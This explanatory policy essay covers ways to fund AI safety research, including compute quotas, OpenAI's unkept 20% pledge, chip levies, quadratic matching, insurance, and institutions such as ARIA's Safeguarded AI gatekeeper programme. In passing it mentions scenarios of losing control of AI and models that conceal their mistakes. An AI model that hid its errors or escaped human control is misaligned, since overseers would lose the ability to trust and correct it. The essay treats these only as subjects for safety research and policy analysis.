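Neither fund's choice of topics clearly drifted. The AI Safety Fund chose near-term work at the outset, and the Alignment Project's known grants fit the slower agenda it advertised. Three companies that had paid for one-year tests of existing models also paid for theory that may never improve a product, when a government institute wrote the call and reviewed the proposals. This is evidence against the view that corporate money always pulls a fund towards quick results, but it comes from only one fund and one round, and the companies' gifts were tiny by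 their standards.

The longest of the first Alignment Project grants should finish in about 2028. By then the backers will know which projects made progress, and most of the innocent explanations for delay will no longer apply. If theorists with good results still can't get funding to continue, that will support the critics much more strongly than the lack of a funding round in the summer of 2026.

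## Proposals to secure money for safety research

When a pooled fund has spent its money, it has to ask its backers for more, and they can refuse. Four kinds of proposal would make refusing harder. A government could require funders and AI companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety research. It could also tax AI chips, add public money to companies' contributions, or require companies to buy insurance from a body that has its own incentive to fund research.

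### A minimum share of research budgets

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Even Britain falls well short. With the extra £120 million from the autumn 2026 budget, the AI Security Institute will receive £360 million of the roughly £1.96 billion that it and UKRI have for AI over four years. Reaching a third, or £653 million, would mean moving about £290 million from other AI research. The real gap is smaller, because "ethical use" would cover some of what UKRI already funds, such as work on bias.

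A minimum share is a form of *ring-fencing*, which means reserving money for one purpose. It also works like a tax on everything else in the budget. If safety must get a share m, every extra pound of other AI research requires m/(1 − m) pounds of safety research, or 50p if m is one third. A company could respond by doing more safety research, doing less of everything else, or moving some projects into a budget that the rule doesn't cover.

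Nobody knows whether a third is the right share, which depends on how much good an extra pound would do. Supporters can reply that a rough rule may still be better than free-riding. A company that raises its safety spending alone may fall behind its rivals, but that risk is smaller if they all have to do the same, which a law can ensure much better than a promise can.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and committed to the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" means computing power.)

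Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%. They said it got much less, through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

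The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved by May 2024 that OpenAI had broken the promise.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company with 100,000 chips sets aside 20,000 for safety research and then doubles its total every year, after four years those 20,000 will be 1.25% of its 1.6 million chips.

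In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise and, if not, what percentage it was giving instead, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that it would still devote 20% of its computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. That purpose is much broader than controlling superhuman AI, and a company could meet such a target with near-term safety work alone. When Leike left, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a plan that put more weight on testing models then in development and less on theories about future ones.

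### Compulsory shares of computing power

A law could set the total for safety research, the dates and the penalties. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, sketched one in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* would require the leading American companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The group is confident that such limits should apply from roughly the point when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Until then, it wants trials with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

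The group doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research, since most projects will probably be a mixture. It would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they do with the reserved computing power. A company that used this power to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors, which would discourage cheating. The minimum reserved share would start near 5%, low enough that little harm would result even if companies spent it all on capability research.

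Compulsory publication could make the research less useful. A company that fears leaks may keep its best code out of the experiments, and tests on older or simpler systems may not reveal much about the newest ones. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design. Outside auditors would rule on requests to withhold more and make sure that any progress on capability was published.

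Safety researchers need more than computing power. A mathematician working on alignment theory may use very little of it, so a company could use its 25% for large experiments and employ no theorists. The proposal would let companies donate the computing power to safety non-profits instead. That would help organisations such as Resolution, which wants AI systems to do much of its theoretical work.

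### Who should give up the computing power

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a company should take extra computing power for safety research from its customers or from its capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, a company moving at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all its programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI on the way. Gan took both figures from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, and neither is an estimate.

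A regulator wants to reduce this risk, but won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. It also won't let any advance in capability arrive more than a year late. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of customers' share of the computing power. If customers alone give up computing power, their share i can therefore fall until

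√(i/45%) = 1 − 0.115, so i ≈ 35%

The safety share rises from 5% to about 15%. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Half of the learning would happen without any reserved computing power, for example because the company studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share s, so the company learns at

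½ + ½√(s/5%)

times its original speed. Tripling the share makes learning only about 37% faster, but this is enough to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

The risk falls further, to 51%, if the company puts more than a third of its computing power into safety research at first and then gradually cuts back. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. Customers also lose less at the beginning, when the company has fewer chips and its models are weaker.

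Taking the computing power from capability research instead slows progress. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability. It also delays the day when capability research is finished and its half of the chips is freed. Customers would lose a lot from that delay if they could then use all of those chips, because their share would jump from 45% to 95%, but much less if they could use none of them.

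| Customers' share once capability research ends | Risk reduction per unit of service lost if customers give up computing power | The same if capability research gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of the extra computing power when the later share is 63.5%. Above that threshold, the company should take the computing power from customers, and below it, the company should also take some from capability research. The threshold rises if the regulator is willing to let customers lose more, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less computing power left.

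Whether capability research should contribute also depends on the starting split. If it begins with more than about 64% of the computing power, cutting its share by one percentage point causes less delay, and it should contribute regardless of how much computing power customers could use later. Anthropic may be in this position. According to its stock-market filing, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that, on these figures, the company should slow its capability work to make room for extra safety research. But the other 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

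These results are for a single regulated company that has no aims of its own and never cheats. The one-year limit on delay stands in for a rival that doesn't react to anything. The danger is also assumed to end once AI outperforms the best experts. In one variant where it continues, a fixed split with the same limit on lost services leaves the risk at 99%. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore no guide to what a real law would achieve. The answer about who should pay depends less on the assumed initial risk. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the policy lowers it to 14%, but the threshold stays at 63.5%.

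### A levy on AI chips

Minimum shares leave the companies in charge of the research, whereas a levy would transfer money from them to a collective funder. As Gan notes, the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should pay for safety research. Jones calculated that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk could be worthwhile even if we gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is more than $300 billion a year, roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

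A much smaller levy would still greatly increase funding for safety research. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 1% charge on this spending would raise about $220 million a year from Anthropic alone, nearly twice the average annual budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The revenue would also rise automatically as the industry grew.

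The Gas Research Institute shows how such a levy can work and how it can end. The American gas industry founded it in 1976, during gas shortages. Interstate pipelines added a surcharge to the price of the gas they carried, with the approval of the federal energy regulator. The regulator also reviewed the institute's research plans. At its height, the surcharge was between one and two cents per thousand cubic feet and raised around $200 million a year. Unlike EPRI's members, who could cut their payments when they began to compete, gas customers could not refuse the surcharge.

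The surcharge did not survive competition either. Once regulators opened the gas market, pipelines worried about losing business to suppliers that didn't have to charge it, and some large customers saw little benefit in paying. In 1998 the regulator approved a settlement that phased the surcharge out by 2004. The institute merged with another gas research body in 2000 and had to look for voluntary backers and contracts. A whole industry can still lobby against a levy, even though the levy stops any one company from leaving the others to pay.

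AI companies could make the same complaint as the pipelines, and they could also build data centres in countries without a levy. Supporters can answer that only a few firms design the most advanced chips, so a government with authority over those firms could collect the levy when they sell chips, wherever the buyer is. Exemptions for small purchases would spare hospitals and universities. It would be harder to stop a later government from spending the revenue on something else. Companies that already fund safety research might also treat the levy as their contribution and cut their own funding.

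### Matching what companies give

A government can also add public money to private gifts. *Quadratic funding*, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed for public goods in general, gives more to projects with many backers. If company i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (Σ√cᵢ)²

and the state pays the difference between F and the gifts. In each row of the table, companies give £4 million in total.

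| Gifts | Project receives | State adds |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies give £1 million each | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = £16 million | £12 million |
| Two companies give £2 million each | (√2 + √2)² = £8 million | £4 million |
| One company gives £4 million | (√4)² = £4 million | Nothing |

A lone donor gets no addition because it already has a reason to pay for whatever benefits only itself. When several companies benefit, each ignores the gain to the others, and the match makes up for this. An extra pound from company i raises F by √F/√cᵢ pounds. If vᵢ is what one more pound of the research is worth to that company, it stops giving when

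vᵢ × √F/√cᵢ = 1, so vᵢ = √cᵢ/√F

Adding this up for all the companies gives

Σvᵢ = Σ√cᵢ/√F = 1

The project therefore grows until another pound is worth one pound to the funders combined, which is the best total for the group. In the earlier model of free-riding, ten funders with a = 10 provided 25 in total when each acted alone, although the best total was 2,500. Under quadratic funding, each of them gives 25 and the project receives (10 × √25)² = 2,500. But the state has to supply 2,250 of that, and the calculation assumes that funders ignore how their gifts affect their own taxes.

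*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests using the method to fund AI safety research. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee each time they trained a powerful model, and some of this money would fund the match. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, and developers would choose which to support.

Companies could cheat the formula. A company that openly gives £4 million to its favourite project gets no match, but if it secretly passes £1 million through each of three other donors and gives the rest itself, taxpayers add £12 million. Companies could also trade favours. If two companies each give £1 million to their own project, each project receives £1 million. If both split their gifts equally between the two projects, each project receives (√0.5 + √0.5)² = £2 million. Trout accepts that the scheme would need defences against both tricks,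 and that quadratic funding has had few tests so far. Large AI companies would be hard to police because some own parts of others. For example, Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count them as one donor or two.

A cap on public matching money limits how much taxpayers can lose to cheating. Suppose one project qualifies for a match of £12 million and another for £2 million, but the state caps its total spending at £7 million. It can pay each project half its match, £6 million and £1 million. But any cheats then take money from honest projects. Every company also has less reason to give, because its gift attracts a smaller match.

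Even with honest donors, the match would amplify companies' existing preferences, such as favoring research on human feedback over safety by design. To address this, Trout proposes charging companies a fee for the risks they create, so that they want research that reduces those risks. The match's success would then depend on setting the fee correctly.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is another way to make companies pay for risk. Trout's 2025 article proposes that the few frontier AI companies should each have to carry about $2 billion or more in insurance against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not meet this requirement with a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have little reason to make its parent more careful.

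Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million of cover. Trout expects this, and hopes it would push the companies to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. If the companies didn't form one, the government could force the insurance industry to provide the cover jointly. Even for a smaller policy, insurers might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered each year. At 6%, $2 billion of cover would cost a company $120 million a year. A mutual should be much cheaper, because it returns any surplus to its members.

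A mutual insurer would have a reason to fund shared research, since a method that prevented accidents at every member company would reduce the claims they all have to pay. Competing insurers have less reason, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer lower premiums. The same spillover makes AI companies underfund research, and it disappears when one insurer covers them all.

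Liability law would affect what kind of research the mutual wanted to fund. If companies were liable only when they fell below normal industry practice, a discovery that raised the standard could expose members to more claims, so the mutual might not want to fund it. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Critics say that insurers can't price a danger with no history of claims. Trout agrees that it would be hard, but points out that government regulators would have the same problem. Insurers can still refuse cover to companies that don't take certain precautions, and charge more to those with larger operations. In other fields, insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them unprepared, and affordable terrorism cover then became scarce.

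Nuclear insurance also suggests what the money would buy. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own engineers, inspects power stations regularly, and sets premiums partly by what it finds. The equivalent for AI would be near-term safety work. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would also pay no more for a $2 trillion accident than for a $2 billion one, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger disaster.

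Trout's 2024 proposal was meant for risks too large for any insurer. The government would provide the cover and set each developer's fee using a survey of experts, who would estimate how likely various disasters were. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had collectively predicted. Developers would also take part, but the government could ignore a company's own estimates when setting its fee. Unlike ordinary insurance, a fee based on the chance of human extinction would give companies a reason to fund long-term research, provided that the experts' estimates were sound.

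### Deciding what counts as safety research

All four proposals depend on someone deciding what counts as safety research and checking that the money was spent on it. Under a minimum share, a company benefits from labelling capability research as safety research. If a fifth of what it declares is mislabelled, a 25% minimum puts only 20% into safety research. Applicants to a levy-funded programme and companies seeking matching funds have the same incentive. A mutual could avoid labels by judging research on whether it reduces claims, but its members would still want it to fund work that also improves their products. Even research labelled in good faith may not be specific to safety, since about half of the safety benchmarks in the safetywashing study were closely tied to general ability.

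Companies don't yet keep the records that an auditor would need. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but it based this on rough labels for a single week in 2026. In its stock-market filing, it said it planned its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Companies that rent out computing power can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, but they can't easily tell whether the training is meant to make the model safer.

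In Gan's model, a regulator must choose a fixed split before knowing how safety research works. In the worst case, with customers able to use all the freed chips, the risk is 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Learning in advance whether safety work also speeds up capability would remove this loss, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

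So far, governments have asked companies to accept supervision more than to provide money. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord sets no minimum amount of computing power for safety research.

Compulsory publication is the simplest check, because an auditor only has to confirm that the work was published. It suits theoretical research, which seldom reveals a company's secrets. Experiments on an unreleased model are harder to publish safely, and an auditor may need an employee's level of access to judge them. METR has had such access at Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project, but Anthropic gave it voluntarily. A law on minimum shares would have to require companies to give it.

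## Proposals to keep a shared body on long-horizon questions

A levy or a minimum share can ensure that safety research gets money, but the people who spend it may still choose quick projects. To prevent this, one design keeps the payers from choosing studies, and another lets a single director back unusual ideas. Governments can also promise money for many years, or pool their researchers and computers in an international project.

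### Keeping payers away from the choice of studies

Companies that choose the research they pay for tend to choose what suits them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry avoided this problem in 1980 by setting up the Health Effects Institute to study how air pollution affects people. Greenbaum (2022), then the institute's president, writes in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that a 1977 law had required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions, and that the two sides didn't trust each other's science.

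EPA and the industry usually pay about half each, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors*. They have to agree on the institute's board, and they comment on its five-year research plan, but they have little say after that. The board appoints a Research Committee without their approval, and this committee invites proposals, picks studies and follows their progress. When a study ends, a Review Committee that had no part in choosing it writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes both the study report and the commentary, whatever the results, according to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*. It takes no position on policy, because if it did, people might suspect that its later findings were meant to support that position.

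This arrangement deals with members' self-interest, but it gives them a new reason to leave. In the earlier example, an independent committee would choose the fifteen-year Project B because it is worth more to society. A member would get about £0.5 million from B and £1.1 million from the quicker Project A. If membership cost £0.8 million, the member would pay it if the committee chose A, but not if it chose B.

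Vehicle makers probably stayed because the law required them to study their emissions anyway, and EPA was more likely to believe a body they didn't control. An AI company would have a similar reason to fund such a body if it had to prove to a regulator that its systems were safe.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) provides good evidence that both sides trusted the institute, reporting that EPA and industry officials considered its work credible and objective. EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar because 24 manufacturers also paid. But the officials were judging a short record, since the institute had finished only four of its first projects by then.

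A harder test came after 1997, when EPA based new air pollution standards on two studies linking fine particles to earlier deaths. Industry groups and some lawmakers doubted the studies. The institute obtained all the data, repeated the analysis and confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025*. It published this result, which supported stricter rules, even though vehicle makers were paying for about half of its core budget. The political argument continued, and in 2013 the House Science Committee subpoenaed EPA for data from the same studies.

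Evidence that governments used the findings comes mostly from people with an interest in saying so. Greenbaum said regulators widely cited the institute's work, and EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) called that work timely and useful.

The institute is a better precedent for honest research than for long-term research. It aims to produce findings that regulators can use immediately, or studies that lead toward such findings. GAO noted that EPA considered at least 44% of the work highly relevant to current issues, and suggested that EPA and the institute talk more to increase that share. An independent committee may therefore face as much pressure to produce useful results soon as one that its funders control.

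Funders can also shift an institute's research to other topics without choosing individual studies. In the year to June 2025, EPA's core grant to the institute fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while its contracts for energy research, mainly on oil and gas, rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. EPA's total funding rose, but less of it was for the institute's original programme. The accounts include no reason for the change, which may partly reflect the timing of the work. The institute spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

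The AI Safety Fund began with a weaker version of this separation, under an outside administrator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites that arrangement as a model for a new pooled fund that would pay outsiders to assess AI systems. It adds that independent management can ease worries about competition law when rivals pool their money. But independent management didn't move the AI Safety Fund toward longer-term work, because its backers had already chosen near-term work.

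### Letting one person choose

Expert panels tend to mark down unusual ideas, and milestones penalise research that fails for years before it works. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the American institute of the same name) avoids some of this by relying on programme directors. A director sets a goal, picks projects that might achieve it and can change course quickly. DARPA has long worked similarly. In 2025, DSIT planned to give ARIA £1.22 billion over four years, about five times as much as the AI Security Institute.

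Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme for safety by design, started in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to AI safety. Suppose a company wants AI to balance supply and demand on a power grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise rule, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI then proposes a plan for running the grid and a proof that the plan obeys the rule. A small program checks the proof, and a "gatekeeper" system blocks any plan that fails. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

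The guarantee is only as good as the model and the rule, so a plan proven safe can still fail if the engineers forgot something about the real grid.

ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit to do the necessary machine learning, and paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months.

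Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. AI companies were improving their models faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon produce many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to pay for. One colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed, as Dalrymple recounted in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025).

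The money went to the programme's mathematical tools instead. ARIA also cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned towards cybersecurity. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave another reason for the change. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient.

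By late 2026, ARIA was giving £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Most of this looks like deployment funding, because the work uses AI to protect other systems. The eight projects also include work on containing AI agents, which is near-term safety work. In a further call, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles and to show that they can get their results into real use. It reviews applications every quarter.

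Some slower research continues. Ammann describes the mathematical tools as long-horizon bets, and one part of the work is on how a small group of people could oversee research by a far larger number of AI agents. But the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, after about three and a half years.

Dalrymple had good reasons for the change. It kept ARIA from spending £18 million on work that companies were likely to do anyway, whereas MCC funded Cyc for ten years and other methods later overtook it. Dalrymple also argued, reasonably, that the programme has to make a difference sooner if AI is going to change society sooner, which favours Project A. However, an impatient director could use the same discretion to drop a slow project that was going well, so it protects unusual ideas only while the director believes in them.

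### Promising money for longer

A fifteen-year project can't rely on a budget that politicians reopen every year, as the EPA's recent funding shows. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by 55%, the House of Representatives by 23%, and a bipartisan Senate bill by 5%, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. The year began in October 2025 without agreed funding. A temporary law then funded the agency, generally at the previous year's level, until Congress settled on $8.82 billion in late January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026). Anyone who depended on an EPA grant had to plan for almost four months without knowing the agency's budget.

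The Health Effects Institute renews its plan and funding every five years, which gives it some protection. For example, EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020. But this protection seems limited, since its core grant fell in 2025.

Britain's four-year settlement is steadier than a yearly budget, but it isn't a binding promise. DSIT says it may move money between years if a project is late, which should help research that takes a long time. It also says it will give lower priority to work that "is not delivering the outcomes expected", and a long-horizon project may seem to fit that description for most of its life. The autumn 2026 budget increased the AI Security Institute's allocation only a year after DSIT had published it, and a government can cut a settlement just as easily.

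An *endowment* is a sum that a funder invests so that it can live on the returns. If the returns after inflation are r a year, paying out A every year for ever requires

E = A/r

At a return of 4%, an endowment that paid £60 million a year, the AI Security Institute's planned budget before the increase, would have to be £1.5 billion. That is more than ARIA's whole allocation for four years. A fund that only has to last n years can be smaller:

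E = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r

For fifteen years, this comes to about £667 million. A minister would still have to find all of it at the start and get little credit for most of the results.

An endowment is also a poor fit for AI if powerful systems arrive soon. After five years, the £1.5 billion fund would have paid out £300 million and would still hold all its capital. If the dangerous period came in the sixth year, most of the money would not have been spent on preparing for it. Spending the same sum over five years would provide about £337 million a year. People who expect powerful AI within a decade should therefore prefer a fund that spends its capital by a fixed date over a permanent one.

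Secure funding doesn't guarantee that an institution will keep its original purpose. The British government created Nesta in 1998 with £250 million from the National Lottery to support science, technology and the arts. Nesta later became an independent charity and now works mainly on early childhood, obesity and household energy. These may be excellent causes, but an endowed institute for AI safety could change its purpose in the same way unless its founding rules specified what the money was for.

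No government seems to have endowed an AI safety institute. The closest private example is Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, most of which is unconditional. It frees Resolution from yearly renewals, but Resolution will have to raise more money to continue after the grant runs out.

### An international safety project

Longer funding terms do not reduce free-riding between countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a joint "AI Safety Project" modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the international fusion experiment ITER. Its 11 authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics.

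The project would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with their developers. It would recruit leading researchers, including some who would not otherwise work on AI safety, to work together on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected governments worried about AI, such as the American and British ones at the time, to start the project with companies and charities. Other countries could join later. The project would publish its safety findings, while member states could own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

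Researchers who work together and don't have to sell anything could pursue questions that a company would postpone. But each government would have to keep paying, and large joint projects can be so slow that a safety method might arrive too late to be useful. The international fusion project ITER once planned to produce its first plasma in 2025, but in 2024 it announced that research operations would begin in 2034.

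Ho and colleagues worried that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced AI. Researchers inside a company can see how its systems work and can object when a colleague is about to do something dangerous. The paper suggests that some researchers could hold posts in both places, and that the problem may shrink if AI safety becomes a profession separate from AI development. A shared project that paid government salaries might also struggle to recruit researchers from companies.

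Access to models may be the harder problem. Outsiders who study a model closely might copy it or learn to build another, so companies would hesitate to give them access. A leak could also spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, keeping information in separate compartments and reviewing results before publication.

They also point out that different research needs different access. Researchers who design tests for dangerous abilities can often use the same kind of access as paying customers. Interpretability researchers need to see inside a model, but an older and less sensitive one may be good enough. Alignment theorists may need no model at all. This is a strong reply for much long-horizon research, but it fails if the newest models behave in ways that older ones don't, and those new behaviors are often what safety researchers most want to study.

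The project might also speed up capability research, a danger that Ho and colleagues don't discuss. Safeguarded AI is a small example. Its tools are open source, and Dalrymple expected AI companies to use them to train models that are better at mathematical proof. He called this a "win-win" because better models would get more out of the tools. Someone who wants AI development to slow down may see it as a drawback.

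As with automated research, the project's value depends on whether it speeds up work on safety methods more than work on the AI systems that need them. A defender can argue that companies already spend so much on capability that a public project would hardly change their pace. This is convincing for computing power but less so for ideas, which can spread easily, as the Texas work on diffusion models did. The project could reduce the risk of advancing capability by choosing problems that get worse as AI improves, such as models that conceal their mistakes. The plan to reward members with commercially valuable inventions would increase that risk.

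Some later proposals increase this risk. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a plan for a "CERN for AI" that would both build advanced general-purpose systems and try to make them trustworthy. Building its own models would solve the access problem but add another competitor to the race. A cautious public competitor might persuade companies to slow down, but this result comes from one of the race models, from 2026, and holds only under that model's assumptions.

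The Alignment Project, which has public and corporate backers from several countries, shares a few features with the plan by Ho and colleagues. However, it funds researchers where they already work. This avoids pulling them out of companies, but it doesn't create a permanent team with its own computers.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it counters | Precedent | Main weakness | Tried for AI safety? |
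|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent selection | Members choosing research that suits them | Health Effects Institute | Payers can cut the budget or change the subject | Partly, in the AI Safety Fund until 2025 and the Alignment Project |
| Programme directors | Cautious panels and rigid milestones | DARPA | The director may turn to quicker work | Yes, in Safeguarded AI |
| Multi-year settlement | Yearly budgets and elections | UKRI | The government can revise it | Yes, for the AI Security Institute |
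| Endowment | Repeated renewals | Nesta | Very expensive at the start, and the purpose may change | Not by a government |
| International project | Free-riding between countries | CERN | Access to the newest models | No |

None of these designs alone determines what the research is about. A funder's founding rules could, but they would have to exclude ordinary product testing while still letting researchers abandon a bad approach. One way to do both is to set the research question and leave the method open. Under such a rule, Dalrymple could still have cancelled Safeguarded AI's £18 million competition, but ARIA would have had to spend the programme's money on other ways to control advanced AI and could not have moved so much of it to cybersecurity.
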